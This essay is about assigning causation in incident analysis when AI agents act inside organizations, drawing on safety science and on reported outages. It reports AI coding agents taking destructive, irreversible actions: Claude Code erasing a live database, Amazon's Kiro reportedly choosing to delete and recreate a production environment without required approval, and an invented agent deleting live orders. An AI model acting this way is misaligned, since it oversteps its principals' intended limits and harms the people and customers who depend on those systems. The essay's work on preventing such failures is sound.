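# How incident analysis should assign causation when AI agents act inside organizations

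## How organizations investigate failures, and what an AI agent adds

Incident analysis means working out why something went wrong and how to keep it from happening again. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and software companies all do it, using methods developed in organizations where people made the decisions and machines carried them out. AI agents fit that arrangement badly. An AI agent carries out tasks by acting through tools such as a browser, a code environment or an account. When an agent deletes a database or breaks into the wrong computer system, investigators still have to name a cause, which could be the person who set the task, the organization that left the database exposed, the company that built the agent, or the agent's own choice of action.

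In this field, an incident is an event in which the use of a system directly or indirectly causes harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

### Cause, blame and remedy

The questions of what caused the harm, who is to blame for it, and what the organization should change can have quite different answers, although people often ask all three at once ("whose fault was this?"). A hospital manager who trims the night shift for sound budgetary reasons may contribute to a medication error without deserving blame for it. A pilot who flies drunk and lands safely deserves blame even though no harm followed. The most useful change may have little to do with anyone's conduct. For example, a drug cabinet that stays locked until the nurse scans the patient's wristband would stop many errors that begin in fatigue, understaffing or confusing labels. Investigators use the term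 "contributing factor" for anything that made an incident possible, more likely or worse, whether or not anyone is at fault for it.

Civil aviation separates these questions by rule. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard for aircraft accident investigation, state investigators' sole objective is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. EU law sets the same limit on the reports that pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers must file, normally within 72 hours of learning of a hazardous event. The law's preamble, which the EU's aviation safety agency reprints in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022), explains that the supply of safety information depends on trust between the person who reports and the body that assesses the report, and that fear of prosecution may discourage people from reporting. Employers, regulators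 and courts still deal with blame in separate proceedings.

### Active failures and latent conditions

Much of the vocabulary of modern investigation comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) contrasts two ways of looking at mistakes. The person approach traces an accident to the forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness of whoever was at the "sharp end", meaning the nurse, pilot or operator in direct contact with the hazard. Its usual remedies are discipline, retraining and another written procedure. Under the system approach, investigators expect people to err and examine how and why the defenses around them failed.

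The system approach distinguishes active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people working directly with the system: slips, lapses, mistakes and violations of procedure. They usually affect the system's defenses only briefly. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers have left in the system, sometimes many years earlier. Some, such as understaffing and time pressure, provoke errors, while others leave lasting gaps in the defenses, such as an alarm nobody trusts or a procedure nobody can follow. Reason adds that the decisions behind latent conditions were not necessarily mistaken, so an investigator can trace a failure to a senior manager's decision without concluding that the manager was at fault.

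Reason uses Chernobyl as his example of an active failure. The operators violated plant procedures and switched off successive safety systems, which triggered the explosion. He argues that the absence of any culture of reporting mishaps in the Soviet Union also played a large part in the disaster. An inquiry that examined only the operators' actions would miss this.

James Reason pictured an organization's defenses as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a layer of defense, such as an alarm, a physical barrier, a trained operator or an administrative check, and each has holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice rarely causes harm. Harm occurs when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Later models drawn from control theory treat an accident as a loss of control over the whole system rather than as a path through barriers.

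Reason objected to the person approach on two grounds. The best people often make the worst mistakes, and mishaps fall into recurring patterns, in which the same circumstances provoke similar errors whoever is on duty. Removing the individual therefore leaves the next person exposed to the same circumstances. He also cited work on aviation maintenance in which assessors judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless. That figure reflects opinions about fault and doesn't measure how much the system contributed, but it suggests that an organization would learn little if it investigated only to punish. There is also a practical argument, which is that managers can look for an untrustworthy alarm and repair it even though nobody can predict the exact form of the next slip.

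An investigator's choice of accident model strongly influences what the investigation finds. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* traces this influence from the model's assumptions to the procedure of analysis and then to the results. In Heinrich's Domino model of the 1930s, an accident is a row of five falling dominoes, and four of the five concern the person: a fault of character, the unsafe act or condition that person created, the accident, and the injury. An investigator using Heinrich's model will therefore tend to find a careless worker in a case where one using Reason's model would find a bad roster.

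### The five whys and the blameless postmortem

Root-cause analysis traces an incident back to the factors that, if corrected, would prevent a repeat. Its best-known form, the "five whys", comes from Toyota's factories. The investigator writes down the problem, asks why it happened, then asks why of each answer, for about five rounds, until reaching a more fundamental cause.

An incident at Google shows the technique's appeal and its weakness. The company keeps racks of machines in other firms' data centers to speed up its services, and it uses automated software to retire old racks, which includes overwriting every disk in them. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes how the software erased one rack correctly but failed at a later step, so engineers ran the process again to find the fault. This time the list of machines to retire was empty, because the first run had already erased them.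 A bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines", and within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of this type in the world. Users noticed only a slight slowdown, since Google's own data centers had the capacity to take over, but reinstalling the machines took two days and auditing the automation took several weeks.

The five whys, as people commonly practice it, follows one chain of questions to one convenient cause, even when other chains are also sound. Suppose an investigator asks why the disks vanished. The software erased them because it treated an empty list as every machine, and it did that because a programmer had built it to read the list that way. The investigator might stop there, since the bug is easy to fix. But asking why one command could reach thousands of servers at once would have led to missing limits on the automation, and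 asking why a second run was dangerous would have led to a process that nobody had made safe to repeat. *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022), a guide for hospital staff from NHS England and NHS Improvement, describes the method as a "very superficial review", unsuitable as a key technique for finding the causes of a patient safety incident in a complex system.

Braun (2026), in *Just Culture and the Psychology of Failure*, a briefing from the Aerospace Corporation, still recommends the five whys, provided that investigators ask them about the organization and the system. This condition helps prevent investigators from blaming individuals. It does less to broaden the method, because investigators still follow a single chain of questions, even when the questions are about management.

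Software companies have largely settled on a different format, the blameless postmortem. This is a written review that concentrates on what allowed an error to happen and leaves out who made it. Google's reliability engineers teach it by comparing two reviews of the disk erasure. The bad version names the engineers, accuses one of "careless ignorance", proposes to make humans less error-prone, and comes out four months after the event. The good version, finished within a week of the incident's close, blames no person or team and gives each proposed change an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a verifiable end state. One change bars any single operation from affecting servers across certain boundaries, which would limit the damage from this bug and from others not yet found.

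Google keeps names out of its incident reviews because engineers who fear public shame become averse to risk and may hide facts that an inquiry needs. The company also reports that changes from one review greatly reduced the reach of a similar incident three years later. This is one firm's account of its own practice, with no comparison group. The method also assumes that people act in good faith on the best information they have.

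### Just culture

The presumption of good faith is sometimes wrong. In a foreword to GAIN Working Group E's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group of airlines, regulators and air traffic specialists, Reason criticized the "no-blame" cultures that spread in the 1990s. These cultures, he wrote, failed to confront people who willfully and repeatedly did dangerous things, and offered no proper way to tell culpable acts from innocent ones. Aviation adopted a remedy called just culture.

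Article 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines a just culture as one in which nobody punishes front-line staff or others for conduct in keeping with their experience and training. The definition does not protect "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts". Under the preamble, people lose this protection only if they commit willful misconduct, or if they show a "manifest, severe and serious disregard" of an obvious risk and also profoundly fail to take the care that the situation plainly required.

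Practitioners usually sort conduct into three classes: human error, at-risk behavior and reckless behavior. As an example of human error, also called honest error, David Marx, a leading writer on just culture, described a driver who drifts above the speed limit without noticing, in an interview with AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. At-risk behavior means taking shortcuts that ultimately raise the risk, such as doing from memory a task that calls for a checklist. Reckless behavior is the conscious disregard of a substantial risk. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* sets out a response to each class: managers redesign the system after an honest error, coach the person after at-risk behavior, and consider discipline after recklessness. An earlier scheme of Marx's had negligence in place of at-risk behavior and intentional violation as a fourth class. In both schemes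 the sorting depends mainly on what the person knew, or should have known, about the risk. The severity of the outcome is a poor guide, since a slip that kills a patient one day may pass unnoticed the next.

The classes are hard to apply. Participants in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture* watched staged scenes of care and classified the behavior they saw. They matched the researchers' classification in about half of all judgments, and in about two thirds where the behavior was reckless. At-risk behavior was the hardest to classify, and participants sometimes judged it to be honest error or recklessness instead. The researchers had chosen scenes near the boundaries between classes, so everyday cases may produce more agreement, but organizations need the scheme most for boundary cases.

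One tool for such cases is the substitution test. In GAIN Working Group E's procedure, the investigator considers someone from the same line of work, with similar experience and qualifications, and asks whether that colleague would have acted differently in light of "how events unfolded and were perceived by those involved in real time". If the answer is "probably not", blaming the person involved serves no useful purpose. The phrase "in real time" guards against hindsight. Braun explains that once investigators know the outcome, they can easily pick out the one reading that mattered from a mass of data that looked unremarkable on the day.

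Organizations place the substitution test at different points in the inquiry. In Reason's decision tree for culpability it comes fourth, after questions about intention, intoxication and knowing violation of procedures, and before one about the person's history of unsafe acts. If peers would have acted differently, the investigator must still check whether poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the difference. In NHS England's *Being fair tool* the test comes first, but managers may not use the tool until a review of the wider system has begun. If peers would have acted the same way, the inquiry normally goes back to the system.

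The test is about fairness, but it also provides evidence about causes. If any competent colleague would have made the same error, replacing the person would have changed little, and the investigator has good reason to look for conditions in the surroundings that led to it. In the GAIN foreword, Reason estimated that aviation organizations judge only around 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events to be culpable.

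### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent consists of a model and scaffolding. The model is a program trained to produce text, including commands for other software, known as "tool calls". The scaffolding is code that passes the model its inputs, runs its tool calls, applies checks, and returns the results so that the model can produce its next step. This cycle repeats until the task ends or something stops it. The developer is the company that builds the model or agent, and the deployer is the organization that uses it.

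Google's disk-erasing software was an older kind of automation. It destroyed the data on thousands of machines, but it followed a script, so its engineers could read the script and find the faulty step. Suppose a deployer had instead told an agent to find out why the rack's retirement had failed and to finish the job. The agent might have rerun the script, noticed the empty list and stopped, written a new command, or looked for an account with wider powers. Investigators would have a harmless instruction, a harmful command, and between them a choice that nobody had programmed or made. In a root-cause analysis, investigators normally expect to find a defect or a human decision at that point.

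Permissions also complicate an investigation, because an agent often works through an employee's account or with a copy of the employee's access rights. When an organization lets an engineer delete a production database, it relies on the engineer's training, caution and desire to keep the job, none of which appears in the access settings. An agent with the same access rights has the permission without those restraints. The log may also record the agent's actions under the employee's name, so investigators have to establish who or what issued a command before they can ask why.

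A deployer can run hundreds of instances of one model, and the developer may supply the same model to thousands of other organizations. Reason observed that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, and this applies even more to instances that share the same training and parameters. His distinction between active failures and latent conditions also becomes harder to draw. The agent issues the harmful command during the incident, as in an active failure, but the tendency that produced it may have been in the model since training, like a latent condition. Defenses are also weaker when one copy checks another's work, because both may miss the same errors.

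Investigators can often replay an AI agent's decision by giving the same model the recorded inputs many times, and they can change one piece of evidence to see whether the action changes. They cannot do this with people, since no one can put an air traffic controller back in the same situation with no memory of the accident. Braun warns that "what if" stories composed after a failure can help with prevention but do not explain why people acted as they did. With an agent, investigators can test a "what if" by experiment. They can also apply the substitution test by measuring how often the model repeats the action, instead of asking colleagues whether they would have done the same. How much the result proves depends on how faithfully investigators can rebuild the original situation and whether the developer still has that version of the model.

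Finally, nobody can discipline an agent in the ordinary sense, because it has no license, salary or career to lose. A developer can retrain the model, and a deployer can rewrite its instructions, narrow its access or withdraw it, but these measures resemble the redesign that follows an honest error more than the sanction that follows a reckless act. The people around the agent can still be punished, so they still have the usual reasons to stay silent. The Just Culture Manifesto in *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), a magazine issue from the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, starts from the premise that people run organizations and mostly go to work to do a good job. *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (Baumgartner and Malakis, 2023) adds that just culture exists to allow for fallible human judgment, and whether it can extend to agents is disputed.

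### Three views of the agent's part

Investigators can fit an agent into their account of an incident in three ways.

Investigators who take the tool view treat an agent's actions as the output of equipment. They assign causation to the people who use and configure the agent, and ask who gave it its task, access and settings.

On the system-condition view, the cause of an incident is the design of the whole system, in which the agent is one fallible component. Investigators ask which permissions, checks, training choices and organizational pressures allowed the agent's error to do harm.

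On the actor view, the agent's own decisions are among the causes of a failure. Investigators examine what information and options the agent had and how it chose, along with the human and organizational factors.

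## The case for treating the agent as a tool

An agent can reach a production system (the live system that customers depend on) only if someone has given it a task, an account and permissions. On the tool view, investigators should trace an incident to those decisions and the people who made them. Unlike the agent, the engineer who sets it to work, the administrator who defines its access and the manager who decides which changes need a second opinion all have duties they could neglect.

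If investigators name "the AI" as the cause, no one has to explain a decision. The finding also gives the organization little to fix, because most deployers cannot retrain a model. Adding "be careful" to the model's instructions is about as useful as the proposal to make humans less error-prone in Google's example of a bad postmortem. If investigators find instead that a particular account could delete a production database, an administrator can remove that permission the same day and check that the change works.

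The engineer Alexey Grigorev treated the agent as a tool when he explained his own mistake. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a setup error on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish real systems from ones that were safe to delete, and it erased the live site and a database holding years of course data. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, helped him recover the data. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that, by letting it both make and execute the changes, he had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. Claude Code has settings that make it ask before it acts, so he could restore those checks himself. However, the tool view is easy to apply here because Grigorev assigned the task, chose the settings and owned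 the data, roles that usually belong to different people in a large company.

### The Kiro outage

Amazon made the argument on a larger scale in February 2026. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had suffered an interruption in December 2025 while its engineers were using Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon builds and sells. The Financial Times reported the event, citing unnamed employees, and Amazon published a rebuttal.

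Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job, and this one allowed more than the company intended. Amazon argued that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It said the event affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer inquired about it. Amazon still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. It had also told the newspaper that AI's involvement was a "coincidence" and that the employee had "broader permissions than expected", in replies quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

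According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent, Kiro, make changes, that Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The environment is the servers, settings and connections on which a service runs. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee as saying that engineers had "let the AI resolve an issue without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

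In its rebuttal, Amazon did not mention what Kiro had done or deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. It called the interruption "brief" without saying how long it lasted. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, so outsiders have little way to check either account.

Amazon and its employees do contradict each other over a second outage. Employees told the Financial Times that the December outage was at least the second time recently that one of Amazon's AI tools had disrupted a service. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The company therefore accepts that there was a second event and disputes where it happened. Press reports also disagreed about which tool was involved.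 Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* named Kiro again, while Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* associated the two incidents with Kiro and Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding assistant. Because so little is known about the second event, it is weak evidence for any view of the agent's role.

Amazon's explanation of the December outage, that the role was too broad, also doesn't explain why nobody stopped the deletion. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports AWS's statement that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that by default it requests authorization before taking any. That request gives a person the chance to stop an action the role would allow. Perhaps the engineer approved the command, so a person made the last decision before the harm. Or someone may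 have set Kiro to proceed without asking, which handed that decision to Kiro before anyone knew what it would be. The employees' accounts fit the second possibility better. According to Gizmodo's summary of them, Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but the company was treating the agent as an extension of its operator, so it had a person's permissions and could push the change without approval.

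### The retail outages of March 2026

Three weeks after the rebuttal, Amazon was defending itself again, this time over four high-severity incidents on its retail website in a single week (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, citing the Financial Times). In the longest incident, on March 5, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours.

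Amazon wrote that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, that only one involved AI tools "in any way", and that in that case "the cause was unrelated to AI". In the same post, it explained that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that Amazon's systems then allowed the engineer's error to have a "broader impact than it should have".

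These statements are consistent only if "cause" has a narrow meaning. By Amazon's own account, the wrong advice was a contributing factor, which is compatible with the tool view. An investigator who finds that a pilot descended too low because of a faulty altimeter will report the altimeter and ask who maintained it, without supposing that the altimeter made a choice. In the retail incident, an investigator who takes the tool view would examine the people who let the wiki go out of date, those who connected an AI tool to it, and those who let one engineer's change spread so far.

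Which of them has the most to repair depends on whether the AI tool reported the wiki page accurately, which Amazon did not say. If it did and the page was wrong, updating the wiki would remove the source of the bad advice. If the tool misread the page, it could give bad advice from a current page too. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* assumes that the tool misread the page, and uses the incident as an example of language models failing to understand what they read. But it offers no evidence beyond the public accounts, and Amazon's word "inferred" is compatible with both explanations. Amazon said that it had "addressed the issue" and updated internal guidance.

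An internal Amazon document prepared for an operations meeting on March 10 originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting. Roytburg credits this account to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, and Nolan reports that CNBC also viewed the documents and described the deletion. Nobody has published the reason for it. The drafter may have claimed more than the evidence supported, and Amazon says that the Financial Times later corrected some of its initial assertions. The draft also does not strictly contradict Amazon's count of one incident, because the draft covered months and the count covered about a week. Still, the deletion removed a suspected contributing factor from a document written to help managers find such factors, which gave the people at the meeting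 one less reason to check whether AI-assisted changes failed more often than others.

Business Insider, as summarized by NDTV, reported from internal documents that Amazon's AI tool Q had helped trigger an outage on March 2 that caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. This may be the wiki incident, which Amazon's post does not date. An outage on March 5 caused 6.3 million lost orders, more than fifty times as many. According to the same documents, it followed a production change deployed without formal documentation and approval, and the report does not mention AI in connection with it. This comparison supports the tool view because the larger failure came from a skipped check, which an organization can enforce whether or not its engineers use agents.

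Amazon's reported response was mostly of that general kind. For 90 days, engineers changing any of about 335 critical systems would need two reviewers and fuller documentation, which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called "controlled friction". The Financial Times also reported a rule specific to AI, under which senior engineers would sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied any such rule existed. The difference matters to the argument because a company has reason to single out AI-assisted changes only if it thinks they carry a risk that other changes do not.

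### Whether any tool could have done it

Amazon's own history supports its claim that any tool or manual action could have caused the December outage. In February 2017, an authorized employee was investigating a slow billing system for S3, the AWS storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the employee was following an established playbook and meant to remove a few servers, but entered one input to the command incorrectly and removed a much larger set. No AI was involved. The company responded by limiting what a command could do, with safeguards to prevent too many servers from going offline at once (Axios, 2017).

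The precedent shows that people make destructive mistakes with the access they have, but not that an engineer would have made this one. The December outage required both permission to delete and a decision to delete. Amazon's argument accounts for the permission but not for the decision. Gizmodo similarly objected that a person could have made the same error, but none did.

Investigators can examine this objection with the substitution test. If many engineers, given Kiro's task and information, would also have deleted the environment, Amazon could fairly call the agent's presence a coincidence. Engineers might have done so, because Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, identifies the operation as a teardown and replacement in CloudFormation, the AWS service that builds environments from templates, and rebuilding from a template can be a sensible repair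 when nobody is using the environment. But if hardly any engineer would have done it to a live service, using an agent made the outage more likely, and an account that mentions only the role omits a contributing factor. How much more likely depends on the rates at which agents and engineers make such choices, and Amazon has published neither.

Amazon's investigators could have given Kiro the same task repeatedly in a copy of the environment, and asked engineers who did not know the outcome what they would have done. The results might also have led to a fix, which weakens the claim that a finding about the agent leaves nobody with anything to fix. Grigorev could only change how he used Claude Code, but Amazon makes Kiro and could make it ask for confirmation before any deletion, whatever the user's settings.

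AWS's own security advice also fits poorly with the phrase "any developer tool". AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* calls agentic AI "a qualitative shift in how software operates", because traditional software executes fixed instructions while an agent plans its own sequence of actions. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, which names Kiro among its examples, warns that coding agents pursue task completion with "no understanding of your organization's risk". An engineer with the same permissions usually has some understanding of that risk. These general warnings to customers prove nothing about the events of December, but they suggest that AWS would not expect an agent and an engineer to use the same permissions in the same way.

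### What access limits can repair

A defender of the tool view can accept all this and still argue that the fix is the same. If the role had not permitted the deletion, the environment would have survived an agent's bad plan, an engineer's typing error or a faulty script. The organization can fix the role without first settling why Kiro acted as it did. AWS draws this conclusion from its own warnings, telling customers in its guidance on agent permissions to "assume an agent can do anything within its granted entitlements" and to design their controls accordingly. Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, told Computer Weekly that the basics, such as giving each user the least access the job requires, have not changed, and that they are "almost more important" when no human is involved.

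This is the best argument for the tool view, and it is largely right about hard limits. If a deployer had to understand an agent's reasoning before restricting its access, the deployer would stay exposed until the inquiry ended.

The explanation still affects which limits to choose. Engineers sometimes need broad permissions, for example to restore a failing service at night, and removing those permissions for everyone would slow such repairs. If agents misuse a permission much more often than engineers do, the better remedy is to give agents a separate, narrower role without changing the engineers' access. If both misuse it equally often, a rule for agents alone would leave half of the problem in place. An organization that knows only that the role was too broad cannot tell which of these cases applies.

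Some tasks also require dangerous permissions. An agent that manages environments must be able to delete some of them. Access settings can specify which ones, but deciding whether it is a bad time to delete them takes human judgment, so organizations use peer review.

Peer review, the one new safeguard that Amazon named, differs from a hard limit because it works only as well as the reviewer does. AWS notes in *Balancing speed and safety* that a single agent can open dozens of pull requests, or proposed code changes, in an afternoon. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were coming to rely on AI so heavily that they had essentially stopped reviewing the code. That is one person's impression, but it is plausible that reviewers give each proposal less attention as proposals multiply and most of them look fine. Peer review would then be weakest where agents do the most work, so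 its value does depend on what kind of tool is making the changes.

The retail incident shows another limit, because the AI tool gave advice and an engineer acted on it, so narrowing the tool's permissions would have achieved nothing. Limiting the reach of any single change would not have improved the advice, but it would have reduced the damage, and Amazon's remark about "broader impact" suggests that the company saw this.

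### What "user error" refers to

Amazon called both incidents "user error", but its published method for incident reviews, correction of error, requires more than that explanation. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* says the process is not for finding someone to blame, and that a reviewer who arrives at human error as a root cause should "always ask why the human error was possible". AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* lists among common mistakes identifying only human error and then providing no training or automation that could prevent it.

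An investigator could apply the method to the Kiro outage using only what Amazon has said publicly. Cost Explorer failed because of a change allowed by an overly broad role, which someone had misconfigured. The misconfiguration survived because nobody had to review access to production. "User error" describes the misconfiguration, but Amazon's fix was to require such a review. Judged by what Amazon changed, the finding was about a permission system. The retail case is plainer, since Amazon wrote in one sentence that there had been a user error and that its systems had let the error spread.

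The public wording still directs attention to a person, without making clear which one. The "user" might be the engineer who ran Kiro or whoever set up the role. If an administrator had given the engineer more access than anyone intended, the engineer's mistake was to use permissions that the company had supplied. Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" does not specify who expected narrower permissions or whether anyone had told the engineer about that expectation.

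Quinn, who writes commentary on AWS, accuses the company of crediting AI when the work goes well and blaming humans when it breaks. He also observes that Amazon had never, to his recollection, publicly demanded that the newspaper correct its coverage of a routine outage. This is evidence about Amazon's motives, but it does not show that its diagnosis was wrong. Amazon does have a motive, since it sells Kiro to the same customers who read its explanations of outages. With most agents, a verdict of user error assigns the cause to a separate company that deployed the product rather than to the developer. Amazon was both developer and deployer, so its verdict assigned the cause to an employee rather than to a product.

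Amazon's public account also follows a single chain, through the permissions. It doesn't explain why Kiro chose deletion or why an agent was working with an engineer's full access. An analyst who treats the agent as a tool would examine the second question. If the employees' account is right, someone at Amazon either decided that an agent should inherit its user's permissions or never considered whether it should, and managers who wanted most developers to use AI every week had reason to want few interruptions. Those people had more control over the outcome than the engineer who happened to be on the job in December.

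## The case for treating the agent as a system condition

An investigator who takes the tool view can stop after finding out who gave an agent its permissions. On the system-condition view, the investigator must also explain that person's decision, because people who configure agents work to deadlines, with partial information, under rules that others wrote. The main arguments for this view come from studies of nuclear plants, ships and aircraft, most of them published long before AI agents existed.

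### Accidents that no single failure explains

The sociologist Charles Perrow built his theory of accidents on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures behind it. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but the failures interacted in ways nobody had foreseen, and the instruments gave readings that were correct but misleading. Following their training, the operators cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, which made matters worse. More than half of the core melted, and all of it might have melted without someone who arrived about two hours into the accident and saw what was wrong.

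Perrow argued that two properties together make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has this property. The second is tight coupling, meaning that steps follow quickly in a fixed order, with few substitutes, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. In a system with both properties, small failures will occasionally combine to defeat the safeguards, however hard people try. Perrow called these system accidents "normal" because he thought them inevitable, although they are rare.

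Agents can increase both properties. An agent that reads a wiki, edits code and restarts servers links parts of a company that people used to link by hand, and it may complete a dozen steps before anyone reads the first. Amazon's retail incident, as the company described it, was such a combination of failures, none of them remarkable on its own.

Perrow did not, however, count Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle, the Exxon Valdez oil spill or the Bhopal gas leak as systems accidents, because designers, managers and workers had all made large and avoidable mistakes. By that standard, an agent that deletes a live database without anyone's approval has usually caused an ordinary, preventable accident. Perrow thought preventable accidents persist partly because of pressure to produce and partly because people with a stake in the result investigate them. He argued that if investigators can blame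 the operators, the organization needs only better operators and can leave their working conditions alone.

He also criticized investigators for blaming an accident on the conditions they find afterward without examining plants where the same conditions were present and nothing happened. Companies that use agents could easily make this comparison after an outage by listing every other agent with equally broad permissions and checking what those agents had done.

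Researchers in a rival school, high reliability theory, are more hopeful about training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level. Perrow, who was a party to the dispute, reports that Scott Sagan tested this theory and Perrow's own on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and found high reliability theory inadequate. Sagan's work also suggests caution about adding a second agent to check the first, because extra safety devices can themselves contribute to systems accidents.

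### Drift toward the boundary

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen added to Perrow's account of why small failures combine by explaining how an organization reaches the point where one small failure is enough to cause an accident. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for less effort, and both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary. People can weaken one of several layers of defense without any visible effect, so they do not learn how close the boundary is.

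Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. He charted the decisions of the shipyard, harbor designers, cargo and passenger managers, schedulers and crew. Some decisions made the ship less stable by adding equipment, excess cargo and too many passengers. Others changed how it docked by moving it to a different route, adding time pressure and changing working patterns. Each decision-maker was trying to save money or time in their own area, and none could see the whole system. Rasmussen argued that even without the final "root cause", "the accident would very likely be released by another cause" at another time.

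A software team could drift in the same way. Suppose its coding agent at first asks for approval before running each command. Nearly all the commands are harmless, so the engineers approve them by reflex and eventually let the agent run without asking. Someone gives it access to the live system for an urgent repair and never withdraws the access. Someone else stops testing the backups, since nobody has needed one for a year. Each change saves time, and none does harm until the agent makes a poor choice. An investigator following Rasmussen would treat that choice as ordinary variation and spend most of the inquiry on how three defenses had weakened without anyone noticing.

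Rasmussen doubted two common remedies. People adapt to an added safety margin and use it up, and a safety campaign works only while managers keep up the pressure. The second doubt could apply to Amazon's "controlled friction", which was to last 90 days. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it. For a team using agents, this might mean a screen that shows which live systems each agent can currently change.

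He also warned investigators against relying on broken rules to explain accidents. People rarely follow work instructions to the letter, and civil servants can go on strike simply by following theirs exactly. So after almost any accident, an investigator can find someone who broke a rule, often by following normal practice.

### Safety as a control problem

Perrow and Rasmussen offer ways of thinking about accidents, but an investigator also needs a procedure. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, supplied one. She observed that most accident models describe a chain of events, which works well when a physical component breaks (Leveson, 2004). Her alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure to keep a system's behavior within safe limits. Engineers use a method based on STAMP, called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), to look for hazards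 in advance, and investigators use another, called CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), after an accident. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the parts of the model, which an invented example can illustrate.

Suppose a company that sells concert tickets asks a coding agent to free up storage by deleting databases left over from old tests. The agent deletes a database called "orders-test-2", which contains live orders. Engineers had moved the orders there two weeks earlier, during a hurried migration, and meant to rename the database later.

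The agent is the **controller**, and its commands are **control actions**. The company's databases are the **controlled process**. **Feedback** is the information that comes back to the agent, such as a list of database names and the results of its commands. The agent uses this feedback and its instructions to form a **process model**, its working picture of the databases. In this case, that picture includes the error that orders-test-2 is a leftover. The agent chooses actions based on its process model through what Leveson and Thomas call the **control algorithm**, which comes from the trained model together with its instructions and scaffolding.

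Other controllers sit above the agent. An engineer gives it tasks and reads its summaries. A platform team sets its permissions, managers set the deadlines, and the developer trains the model and hears about some of its failures. Leveson and Thomas caution that a line of control on the diagram does not imply obedience. An instruction from the engineer, such as "never delete live data", is a control action, but the analyst still has to ask what happens if the agent does not follow it.

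The analyst next looks for unsafe control actions, which Leveson and Thomas divide into four kinds. Few commands are dangerous in every situation, so the analyst must state the context in which each one would lead to a hazard.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example from the ticket company |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take a necessary action | The agent makes no backup before it changes a live database |
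| The controller takes an action that is unsafe in that context | The agent deletes a database that is receiving customers' orders |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the old database before it has checked the new copy |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent blocks new orders during copying but lifts the block before the copy is complete |

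When listing unsafe actions, the analyst describes the actual conditions and leaves the controller's beliefs for later. The analyst writes "the agent deletes a database that is receiving orders" rather than "the agent deletes a database that it mistakes for a test", because the second version already assumes an explanation. An unsafe action stays on the list even when a safeguard exists, because safeguards such as backups may fail when they are needed.

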